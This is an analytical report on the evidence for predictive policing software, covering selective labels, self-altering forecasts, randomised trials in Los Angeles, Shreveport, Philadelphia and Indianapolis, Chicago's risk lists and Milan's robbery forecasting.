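People reading crime figures make the same mistake as the software. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 182 Colombian police captains saw the number of crime reports in two fictional neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported in each. A neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate has had about 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate has had 200. The captains chose the right neighbourhood 77% of the time when it also had more reports, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. In another version, one neighbourhood started with a higher reporting rate, and choosing a neighbourhood raised its rate in the next round. In that version, 37% of the captains kept predicting too much crime in the neighbourhood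 that had started with the higher rate.

Some captains also received advice from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates. Those who ignored reporting rates tended to override it. This weakens the case for the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed, which only helps if officers follow the corrected forecasts.

### When success looks like a false alarm

The fall in serious crime that Jabri measured raises the selective labels problem again, because prevented crimes leave no record. The "label" is the true outcome of a case, and the problem is that it is known only for some cases, depending on what was decided. Wei (2020) notes in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant would offend on bail only if it grants bail. Outcomes can also be missing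 for the cases where staff took no action. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes child protection hotlines where the outcome is known only for the calls that staff decide to take further.

The same problem arises in medicine. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a test's accuracy are wrong if only selected patients also get the definitive test.

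The more harm interventions prevent, the less accurate a threat detection system appears. Suppose a system flags 100 people, 40 of whom would hurt someone if nobody intervened, so its true precision is 40%. If nobody acts, all 40 hurt someone and an evaluator calculates the right figure. If interventions stop half of them, precision appears to be 20%. If interventions stop them all, every flag looks like a false alarm.

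Retraining makes the problem worse. In the new data, people with those warning signs did no harm, so the next version stops flagging them, and the harm the software had been preventing returns. The agency may then conclude that the threat has grown and repeat the cycle.

An agency can also make the opposite mistake and count 100 threats stopped when none of the 100 people hurts anyone. The data would be the same whether all 100 were dangerous and the intervention worked perfectly or all 100 were harmless from the start. Collecting more data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases.

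Other kinds of data can help correct this distortion. A hold-out, in which the system leaves a random sample of flagged cases alone, shows how often flagged cases lead to harm without intervention. Where that would be too dangerous, researchers can sometimes use differences between reviewers. If similar cases go by chance to a strict reviewer and a lenient one, the outcomes of cases the lenient reviewer left alone suggest what would have happened in those the strict reviewer acted on. Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. In research on predicting recovery from brain injury, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, and *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to the rest. Such estimates are imperfect, but they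 may be all that is available for a murder plot or for an AI account that the company has already banned.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Computer scientists study both kinds of loop as performative prediction, a framework introduced by Perdomo and colleagues for forecasts that affect the thing they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model, so the aim is a low error on the data that appear after people have acted on its forecasts.

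A small example shows what this changes. A district would have ten burglaries a week with no patrols. For a forecast of *f* burglaries, the police send enough officers to prevent a quarter of *f*, so

burglaries = 10 − 0.25 × *f*

A forecast of ten burglaries prompts patrols that reduce the number to 7.5. If the software uses 7.5 as its next forecast, police patrol less and burglaries rise to about 8.1. As the software keeps updating its forecast this way, burglaries settle at eight. Only a forecast of eight comes true, because it prompts patrols that prevent two of the ten burglaries that would otherwise happen. Economists including Franco Modigliani showed in the 1950s that such a forecast exists in principle, as long as outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

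The software may never settle on an accurate forecast if the police response is too strong. Suppose the police send enough officers to prevent every burglary in the forecast. If the software forecasts ten burglaries one week, none occur, so it forecasts zero for the next. The officers leave, and ten burglaries follow. Patrols would swing back and forth every week, and every forecast would be off by ten.

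*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also points out that a forecast that comes true isn't necessarily the most useful one. In the first example, an exaggerated forecast of 12 would bring burglaries down to seven. That forecast would be less accurate but prevent more crime, although the extra officers would have to be hired or moved from other work. An evaluator who saw eight burglaries forecast and eight recorded would call the software accurate, but couldn't tell from those figures that it had prevented two. Detecting that effect takes a comparison district with no patrols.

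A system can also distort its data without anyone intending to act on its forecasts. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac note that many people attribute this to Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu.

### Offenders who learn

Some offenders find out what the system looks for and change what they do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, counts this as performative too, since people who change their behaviour to get a different result from a model also change its data.

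Suppose 80 of last year's 100 card frauds were foreign purchases above £300. A rule that declines such purchases would have caught 80% of last year's frauds, so the bank launches it. Thieves notice the declined payments, and half of those who used to make large purchases switch to smaller ones. The rule now catches 40 frauds in 100. The 80% figure was correct for last year, but no thief had encountered the rule then. Testing on the latest month before launch has the same flaw. Only data from after the launch include the thieves' response, and those data also become outdated when thieves change tactics again.

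Offenders probably adapt faster when they can easily tell why they failed. A card thief knows within seconds that a payment didn't go through and can try again with another amount, but a burglar who sees a police car can't tell whether software sent it. Jabri makes the related point that traditional hot spots stay in the same place long enough for offenders to learn where the patrols are, whereas PredPol's boxes change every shift.

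Adaptation can also displace crime. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that predictive policing suppresses crime where the police concentrate and increases it where they don't. Jabri found that crime also fell in the eight boxes around each patrolled one. But each box is only 500 feet across, so this test would miss a burglar who drove to another part of the city. It would also miss one who switched to a crime that the forecasts didn't cover.

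## Randomised trials of crime prediction

Jabri had to look for unpatrolled boxes that happened to resemble the patrolled ones. In a randomised trial, researchers create the comparison group by drawing lots. Suppose a police force patrols the 20 streets that had the most burglaries last month, and burglaries there fall by a third. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because a street usually gets onto such a list partly through bad luck. If the force instead lists the 40 worst streets and draws lots to choose which 20 to patrol, the other 20 will on average have had the same bad luck, weather and school holidays. The number of burglaries on those 20 is therefore an estimate of how many the patrolled streets would have had without the patrols.

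A randomised trial tests only what is assigned at random. If researchers randomise which streets get a patrol, the trial tests patrols. To test a forecast, they have to send out the same patrols in both groups and randomise only how the police choose the places. Few trials of predictive policing have done this.

Random assignment can also produce unequal groups by chance, especially when the groups are small. Researchers therefore report a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the treatment made no difference. By convention, they call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

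### An algorithm against a crime analyst

The best-known trial ran in Los Angeles from November 2011 to January 2013, and Brantingham and colleagues took their arrest data from it. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, describes the method. Every day, a crime analyst and the aftershock algorithm behind PredPol each drew a map for the same police division, with 20 boxes per shift, each 150 metres square. Once both maps were finished, a random number generator decided which one the officers would get. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew whether the analyst or the algorithm had drawn theirs. Officers were to spend their free time on shift in the boxes and police them as they saw fit. The trial covered 510 days across three divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest.

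A fair accuracy test needs maps that nobody acts on, since patrols may prevent the crimes that the map predicts. In Southwest, the researchers counted the crimes inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map, and the crimes inside the analyst's boxes on days when officers had the algorithm's map. In Kent, England, they ran only an accuracy test and sent no officers to either set of boxes. The table shows the share of the targeted crimes, mostly burglary and vehicle crime, that fell inside the boxes.

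| | Algorithm's boxes | Analyst's boxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |

The algorithm therefore predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Both did far better than chance, because the boxes covered only about 1.3% of Southwest and 0.1% of the Kent districts. But more than 90% of crimes happened outside the algorithm's boxes.

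The algorithm seems to have outperformed the analyst partly because its boxes moved less. In Southwest, 97% of them appeared again the next day and 62% were still there a month later. The analyst tended to put boxes on the latest crimes, and only 27% of those boxes reappeared the next day. A list of the blocks with the most crime over the past year would also change little, but no officers in the trial used one to guide patrols.

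### Where the 7.4% comes from

Mohler and colleagues also reported that patrols using the algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4%. They calculated this by comparing each division's daily crime count with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average patrol time of 31 minutes per box per day, that works out to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 expected without patrols. On days with the analyst's map, the reduction was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

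The trial randomised the choice of map but not the amount of patrolling. Officers went to the boxes when they had time between calls. On quiet days they get fewer calls and there is less crime, so more patrol time would coincide with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody. Mohler and colleagues correctly point out that the random choice of map made patrol time independent of the map, but it doesn't remove this link between patrol time and crime.

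The estimate of 4.3 crimes prevented a week is also hard to reconcile with what happened inside the boxes. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes had about 2.8 crimes a week when officers weren't using them and 2.3 when they were, a fall of half a crime. If the estimate is right, patrols must have prevented most of the crimes outside the boxes. This could happen, because a burglar who sees a police car may go home for the day, but the trial has no direct evidence of it.

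The random draw does support a simpler comparison, between all the crime in a division on the algorithm's days and on the analyst's days. The published counts give these averages:

| Division | Days with algorithm's map | Crimes per day | Days with analyst's map | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.6 | 62 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.7 | 82 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.4 | 117 | 8.4 |

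Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days. With roughly 2,000 crimes on each side, chance could easily produce that gap, and the data fit anything from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 5%. If a patrol's effect lasts into the next day, switching maps from day to day would also make any difference look smaller than it was. So the trial leaves open whether the better forecasts reduced crime.

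Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of the other five authors sat on its advisory board. The paper discloses these ties. They don't make the counts wrong, but they are a good reason to check the choice of headline figure, particularly as the paper uses the same calculation to project savings of about $17 million a year for Los Angeles.

### The same contest in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial that randomised districts instead of days. RAND evaluated the trial, which lasted from June to December 2012. The police grouped six districts by their level of crime, then drew lots to decide which three would use forecasts. Officers in those three received maps from a statistical model that estimated the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Officers in the other three received conventional maps of recent crimes. Both groups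 had overtime money for special operations, so in principle only the maps differed.

Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the forecast districts and 24 in the others, compared with the same seven months of the previous year. The standard error of the 16-crime difference, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, was 54, so the trial showed no statistically significant benefit from the forecasts.

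However, the trial had only three districts on each side, which left it little chance of detecting a real effect. RAND calculated that chance as 10% to 30%, when researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by around 30% for the trial to detect it reliably, which is more than a better map could be expected to achieve. The result is therefore weak evidence against the forecasts.

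The police also didn't carry out the plan as written. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but the meetings never happened. Officers in the forecast districts worked 1,100 to 1,300 overtime hours a month in the summer but only 350 to 450 from September, as people fell ill, went on leave or chose other overtime. One command put two officers in each car, one to drive and one to watch the street, and told them to stop and talk to residents. The other put one officer in each car, who also had to answer ordinary calls.

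In the first command, property crime fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to the comparison districts over the first four months. Advocates could reasonably call this a sign that forecasts can reduce crime when officers act on them, but how hard each command worked was not randomised, and RAND ran many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Crime in the two groups of districts had also diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. The fall continued in September and October, after overtime had dropped sharply, and in November and December the same districts did worse than the comparison districts.

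Officers said they already knew where the hot spots were, and the predicted squares barely changed from month to month. They thought the real benefit was having time to talk to people and collect information. The forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less, although RAND had to assume that both groups would otherwise have spent the same.

### What a patrol car adds

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assumed that software could forecast crime better than chance and asked what officers should do with the forecast. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers were told at the start of each shift which places the software had picked, and went there when they could. In the second, a marked police car also patrolled those places almost exclusively. The third group had an unmarked car instead,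 often with officers in plain clothes. The fourth carried on as usual without access to the software.

The software, HunchLab, picked three 500-foot squares per district for one eight-hour shift a day. The researchers ran the experiment for three months on property crime in the summer of 2015, then drew lots again and ran it for three months on violence the following winter. Since a car can't patrol a single city block without driving through the streets around it, they counted crimes in the three squares and all the squares touching them. These were the results for property crime, compared with the districts that carried on as usual:

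| | Estimated change in property crime | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officers told of the forecast | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more |
| Unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more |
| Marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more |

People usually quote the 31% fall with marked cars. Its interval runs from a very large reduction to a large increase, and its p-value was 0.208. Ratcliffe and colleagues call this p-value two-tailed, meaning that it counts large gaps in either direction. It looks one-tailed, because an estimate this close to zero relative to its uncertainty would normally have a two-tailed p-value of about 0.44. The effect isn't significant in either case, and they describe the evidence as modest.

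The project's website, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, equates the 31% reduction with only about three fewer property crimes per district in three months. A car assigned to the forecast squares for eight hours a day would work up to 720 hours over that period, or up to 240 hours for each crime prevented. The researchers estimate that doing this every day in all 21 of the city's geographic districts would prevent 256 property crimes a year. Police might well find a better use for 21 patrol cars, though the cars in the trial also answered calls inside the squares.

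The researchers looked for displacement into the eight hours after each patrol, but property crime in the marked-car areas was about 40% lower in those hours too (p = 0.072). Weekly property crime across the marked-car districts was also an estimated 3% to 8% lower than in the comparison districts, so there is no sign that offenders moved a few streets away. However, Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked more than 130 offenders how they would react to two police cars driving past. Of those offenders, 63% expected to wait or go elsewhere to commit the crime, while only 23% would have dropped the idea that day.

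The forecasts had no detectable effect on violent crime. Estimated violent crime was higher than in the comparison districts by 24% with marked cars, 56% where officers only heard the forecast and 4% with unmarked cars. None of these differences was significant, and Ratcliffe and colleagues know of no theory that would explain them. The five comparison districts together had only 24 violent crimes in the relevant areas and hours over the three months, so a few assaults could change the percentages a lot.

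Some features of the trial may have hidden a larger effect. The software had to choose three squares in every district, even quiet ones, and it varied its choices slightly so that officers wouldn't get bored. Cars broke down, and officers who made an arrest could be away for the rest of the shift. The police cars had no location trackers, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts to see where officers spent their time. Some officers also suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars.

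The trial provides little evidence about the value of the forecast itself. The comparison districts had neither the software nor a dedicated car, so the marked-car result combines the effects of both. The districts where officers were only told the forecast come closest to a test of prediction alone, and property crime there was no lower than in the comparison districts.

In a follow-up summarised on the project website, Taylor, Ratcliffe and another colleague assessed four hypothetical changes to the design. Only one, which used larger patrol areas, gave an acceptable chance of detecting an effect. This is awkward for predictive policing, which aims to direct officers to very small areas, because smaller areas and shorter shifts leave fewer crimes to prevent or count.

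### Weighting crimes by their harm

*The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment*, by Carter, Mohler and colleagues, compared two kinds of forecast over 100 days in the summer of 2019. The researchers paired the city's 78 patrol areas by past level of harm and randomly assigned one area in each pair to each kind. In half of the areas, software used a cost estimate for each kind of event, such as $41,247 for a rape, $7,864 for a road crash and $3,922 for a drug overdose, and sent officers to the three squares with the highest expected cost. In the other half, it sent them to the squares with the most expected assaults and robberies, whatever their cost. The software chose new squares every three hours.

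Patrols reduced total social harm in the areas where police used the cost-weighted forecast. They had no detectable deterrent effect in the areas where police used a forecast of violent crime, made with a method similar to the one from Los Angeles. Arrest rates rose with police activity in the high-harm squares, but not disproportionately for any racial or ethnic group, and officers didn't use force more often.

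The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) reports an effect of $38.60 less harm for every 10.4 minutes of policing (p = 0.03). As in Los Angeles, an effect measured per minute of patrol could partly reflect officers patrolling more when they are less busy. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the trial "very rigorous" and its effects as mixed. The result suggests that the choice of target matters, but every area had a forecast, so the trial doesn't show whether a police force should buy one.

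### Choosing people instead of places

A forecast of who will be involved in a shooting can be used for more than directing patrols. Chicago's police risk list gave officers scores without a clear plan for using them. The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) Chicago, a separate programme run by community organisations, had such a plan from the start. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) tested the programme with 2,456 men from five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods.

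An algorithm picked some of the men for the programme from arrest and victimisation records, local outreach workers recommended others, and staff found the rest by screening men leaving prison or jail. Some of these men were then randomly chosen to be offered 18 months of paid, supported work with group cognitive behavioural therapy, in which participants practise noticing their thoughts and reacting less dangerously. Those who weren't offered a place could use other services.

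The programme did find men at extreme risk. Before they joined the study, 35% had been shot, and they had been arrested more than 17 times on average. Over the next 20 months, the comparison group suffered 11 shootings or homicides per 100 men, 52 times the rate for an average Chicago resident. Without the programme, the men in the study would have made up around 6% of the city's shooting and homicide victims. Of the men offered a place, 55% attended at least one day, about the same share as in programmes for people at much lower risk.

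Before analysing the data, the researchers chose a main outcome, which was the average of three measures: how often the men were victims of shootings or homicides, how often police arrested them for those crimes, and how often police arrested them for other serious violence. The programme had no detectable effect on this average. Participants scored 0.049 standard deviations lower than similar men in the comparison group, a very small difference (p = 0.26).

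The average combined three measures. Participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides and 12% fewer shooting and homicide victimisations, but 11% more arrests for other serious violence. The fall in arrests for shootings and homicides had a p-value of 0.05 on its own, but testing three outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, and after correcting for this the p-value was 0.13. The estimates for the other two measures were too imprecise to interpret.

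The researchers had also planned to compare the three ways of choosing men. Men recommended by outreach workers had 79% fewer shooting and homicide arrests and 43% fewer victimisations than similar men in the comparison group. The first result remained significant after correction (p = 0.03), and the second came close (p = 0.08).

This could mean that outreach workers know something that the algorithm doesn't. They often left out men who they thought weren't ready to change, so they were judging who would respond to help as well as who was in danger. In the formula at the start of this report, response to help belongs to the last term, the share of cases that the intervention changed, while a risk score informs only the earlier terms. But the outreach workers were only partly right about who would respond, because violence fell only among those of their men whom the algorithm also rated as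 high risk. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that people and algorithms chose better together than either did alone. This is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. Men were not randomly assigned to a selection method, and those referred by outreach workers also seem to have taken part in more of the programme.

The programme looked much better when the researchers weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. It saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant (p = 0.03), or four to 18 times what it cost. The range is wide because estimates of the cost of a shooting vary. The result is fragile because it depends heavily on a few very costly events. The 65% fall in shooting and homicide arrests amounts to 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants, or roughly 15 fewer among all the men who took part. Arrests also cover only the shootings that police believe they have solved.

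Bhatt and colleagues argue that a city shouldn't decide on statistical significance alone, because most of the plausible range for the main outcome indicates less violence and the alternatives have their own costs. This is a fair argument for repeating the programme, but it doesn't make the cost estimate a better guide than the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance and which showed no clear effect.

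### Counting the strong studies

In their review *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), Youngsub Lee's team found that only six of 161 studies tested an intervention in the field, and that five of those six showed some effectiveness. Their review includes any place-based strategy that uses more than one source of data, and many of those strategies involve no forecasting algorithm.

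| City | Basis for choosing places | Compared with | Tests a forecasting algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowell | Ranking of emergency calls, plus officers' knowledge | Similar hot spots, by lot | No |
| Nashville | Past crashes, crimes and drink-driving | No comparison group | No |
| Cardiff | Police, population and hospital data on violence | Other British cities | No |
| Philadelphia | HunchLab forecast | Usual policing | Yes |
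| Indianapolis | Forecast of social harm | Forecast of violent crime | Yes |
| Shreveport | Statistical model | Ordinary hot-spot maps | Yes |

Only three of the six studies tested a forecasting algorithm. Shreveport was the only one that compared an algorithm with ordinary maps while giving both groups patrols, and it was the one that found no significant effect. The successes in Lowell, Nashville and Cardiff may be real, but they are evidence for methods other than forecasting algorithms. In Lowell, officers analysed the problems at 17 hot spots and chose a response for each, and calls to the police fell by about 20%.

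The review also treats the Philadelphia result as significant, although the trial's own paper reports that it isn't. It leaves out the Los Angeles trial because the algorithm there used only police crime data. This rule reflects the review's main concern, which was police forces merging many databases, but it excludes the only other trial that compared an algorithm with people using equivalent patrols.

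Lee and his colleagues warn that journals are more likely to publish successful studies, and conclude that the evidence is too limited to call these systems effective. Lee told the workshop in 2024 that the field still needed randomised trials with clearly specified interventions.

### Does the forecast help, or only the patrol?

There is far more evidence on traditional hot-spot policing, which needs no forecasting software. The Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy, has reviewed it several times. Carter and colleagues report that an updated review of 65 studies found robust evidence that hot-spot policing reduces crime. The review found little displacement, and nearby areas often benefited.

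The results vary a lot. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, the Campbell review, includes an early experiment in Minneapolis that cut calls to the police from residential addresses by 15% in the first six months, but by only 6% over the full year. It made no significant difference at commercial addresses. When police in St Louis targeted three drug locations, some of the problem moved to addresses near one of them. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reported on a trial in Bogotá in which researchers used crime records from more than 138,000 street blocks to track effects on neighbouring streets. Intensive policing by itself didn't significantly improve security in the hot spots.

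Still, the patrols have worked in some places without any algorithm. In Philadelphia in the summer of 2009, Ratcliffe and another team sent more than 200 officers on foot to violent hot spots. The team ranked areas by three years of past crime, giving recent years more weight, and picked 120 hot spots. They paired these and randomly chose one from each pair to get patrols, leaving 60 for comparison. After 12 weeks, violent crime was 23% lower in the patrolled areas, a significant difference. But the officers were there for 16 hours a day, five days a week, which few police forces could afford for long. A simple ranking can capture much of the harm. In the English town of Southend, *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence* describes 20 spots that covered 2.6% of the town but accounted for 41% of its harm from community violence in the previous year.

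Most of any gain from predictive policing probably comes from the patrols rather than the forecasts. Trials in which one group got extra patrols have often found less crime in that group. The trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport, where both groups were meant to get equal patrols, found no reliable difference between forecasts and older methods. Defenders of the forecasts can fairly reply that neither trial was large enough to detect a small benefit, and that an algorithm which predicts twice as much crime ought to help officers prevent more of it.

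More accurate predictions should prevent more crime, but probably not much more. In Southwest Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Even if patrols stopped every crime in their boxes, the algorithm's map would prevent only another 2.6% of the division's crime, apart from any effect on the surrounding streets. A trial would need more than 20,000 crimes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, about ten times as many as the Los Angeles trial had.

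The algorithm may still be worth having for the analysts' time it could save, even if its forecasts prevent no extra crime. The Los Angeles analysts each spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day choosing their boxes and the Kent analyst spent 3 to 4, while the algorithm did it automatically. The time saved would have to be worth at least the price of the software.

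## Comparison studies and accuracy checks of deployed police systems

Few police forces that bought forecasting software tested it in a randomized trial. For the rest, evaluators have to use existing records to estimate what crime would have been without the software. The simplest method compares crime before and after a force adopted it. This assumes that crime would otherwise have stayed the same, so the method fails if crime was already changing.

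Comparing changes in crime between areas with and without the software helps separate its effect from citywide influences such as a mild winter. The estimate is right only if crime in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the software. A matched comparison uses people or places that the software wasn't applied to but that have similar records, such as age and past arrests. It can't account for anything the records leave out, such as a feud or a new job.

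### A fall in crime in Atlanta

In 2013 the Atlanta police tried PredPol in two zones. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, total crime fell by 8% in one and 9% in the other, and rose in the zones without the software. The police then introduced PredPol across the city.

The comparison zones make this better evidence than a plain before-and-after figure, but it is still weak. If the police picked zones that were having an unusually bad year, crime there would probably have fallen anyway. A pilot may also bring extra patrols and closer attention from commanders, and either could reduce crime without a forecast. Two zones are too few to separate an effect from ordinary variation, as were Shreveport's six districts. Once all of Atlanta had the software, no comparison zones were left for a longer study.

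### Chicago's list of people at risk

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND study, is a more careful evaluation. It examined the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model from arrest records, using only two facts about each person: how many homicide victims had been arrested with that person, and how many more had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list.

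The police weren't willing to choose people for the list at random. But each district had to list its own 20 highest scorers, and headquarters changed some of the names, which left many people with similar scores off the list. Saunders and colleagues started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the listed people. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its average risk score was still lower than the listed group's, at 209 compared with 269, so the researchers adjusted for the difference.

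The table shows how likely each outcome was over the following year for listed people relative to similar unlisted people. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Relative likelihood | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Homicide victim | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |

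The study did not find that people on the list were safer, but it could have missed a real benefit, because the interval for shooting victims runs from a 63% reduction to a 75% increase.

The only significant difference was in arrests for shootings, which were nearly three times as likely for listed people. That result rests on the arrests of nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Police records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine, and one of those shootings had happened before the list existed. The list forecast who would be killed, but the Chicago police told the researchers that officers looked at the people on it as possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues think this explains the arrests better than the list provoking violence.

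Otherwise, officers did little with the list except contact people on it. In one of the 22 districts, the commander and someone from a local charity visited listed people to warn them and offer help. In more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers observed at the police's regular command meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

Saunders and colleagues also checked Chicago's homicide figures, which show how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The city had about 3.9 fewer homicides a month after the list was introduced, a statistically significant fall. The researchers then repeated the calculation as if the list had begun in each of the six months before it actually did. Every false starting date gave a larger fall, up to 6.3 homicides a month, because homicides had started to decline before the list existed.

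Citywide homicide counts could hardly have shown an effect of the list. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list began, and three of the victims were on it. Saving all three would have lowered the monthly average by a quarter of one homicide, while the monthly count was typically 38 and often varied by ten or more.

### The later versions

The police called these findings "no longer relevant", according to BBC News' *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. They said they now used a more elaborate model, which included recent arrests for violence, to arrange visits to people on the list and their families. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The police had a reasonable point, since findings about a model with two inputs are weak evidence about a better one.

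But nobody tested whether the more accurate version prevented any harm. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, although a federal grant included money for evaluating the fifth. The developers' 29% measures only accuracy, and it counts a prediction as correct whether the person became a victim or an offender.

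The inspector general found that the scores were unreliable. The police didn't update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so the scores didn't reflect anything a person had done or suffered in that time. By July 2018, almost 400,000 people had one. Anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even for a minor offence, while a gunshot victim whom the police had never arrested did not. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. One district commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police data confirmed this for 16%.

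The scores could also harm people. Police used them to help decide whom to visit with a warning, and people they had visited could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if they had never been convicted. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. It had received $3.8 million in grants.

### How an accurate forecast can prevent nothing

Gun violence in Chicago is fairly predictable. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on police records of almost 644,000 people and tested it on a later 18-month period. In the paper's 2024 revision, 83 of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk (16.6%) were shot in that period, which is 106 times the citywide rate. An earlier version reported almost 13%, or 128 times the citywide rate.

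The researchers predicted who would be shot rather than who would shoot someone, because the police hear about nearly all gunshot injuries but make arrests in fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings. A model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to arrest. On average, the predicted risks were about right for Black, white and Hispanic people. The model used more than 1,400 facts about each person, but a simple linear model using ten of them found 419 victims in a group where the full model found 486.

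This result is possible even if the list saved nobody. Heller and colleagues' model estimates how many people will be shot if the city carries on as it is, while prevention depends on how much someone can change that number. If officers warned all 500 people and the warnings made no difference, all 83 victims would still be shot and the forecast would be just as accurate.

The forecast also limits what an intervention can achieve. Chicago had 4,244 shooting victims in the test period, and the model could not score a third of them because they had too little contact with the police. The 500 people ranked highest included 2% of the victims, so a programme that halved the risk for all 500 would prevent about 42 shootings, or 1% of the total. Expanding the programme to the 4,244 people ranked highest would reach 11.5% of the victims, but it would also include many more people who were not shot,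 almost nine in ten of the group.

Heller and colleagues still think the forecast is worth using. They value the harm from a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million, so halving the risk for the top 500 people would justify spending up to $190,900 on each. Nobody has yet shown that a programme can halve the risk. READI, which used a closely related model, had no clear effect on its main outcome. A good forecast does make such programmes easier to test. To detect a halving of risk, a trial would need 680 people from the top 1% of the model's ranking, but 1,092 from the next 1%.

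They also argue against using the forecast to direct the police. It identifies likely victims, who may not be likely offenders. It is also wrong about most individuals, and those errors matter more when they lead to police attention than when they lead to an offer of help.

The R Street Institute cites a review of about two dozen evaluations of focused deterrence, in which police and community groups warn people at high risk and offer them help. Most of the programmes reduced violence. Saunders and colleagues point out that police and community groups chose the people in such programmes without predictive software. That supports the view that Chicago's list failed mainly because officers had no good response to it.

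### Catching robbers sooner in Milan

Police in Milan used forecasts to try to arrest robbers in the act. Mario Venturi, a local officer, created their software, KeyCrime. After each robbery of a business, a small team interviewed the victims, collected camera footage and used the software to link the crime to earlier ones by the same people. Patrols then received a description of the robbers and a forecast of where and when they would strike next. Robbers often followed patterns. In about 70% of cases, a group robbed the type of business it had robbed most often before, and 58% of repeat robberies took place within a week.

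*Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni 2019) compares Milan's two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, which have similar cars, weapons and duties. They divide the city into three sectors and swap about every six hours, so which force handles a given robbery is close to random. In 2008 and 2009, only the Polizia had the software's forecasts. Comparing the forces on each group's first robbery tests whether one was better even without forecasts, because the software had no data on the group yet. The table shows the share of robberies that each force solved before the same group committed another.

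| | Carabinieri (no forecasts) | Polizia (forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Group's first robbery | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| Second | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Third | 8.7% | 22.4% |
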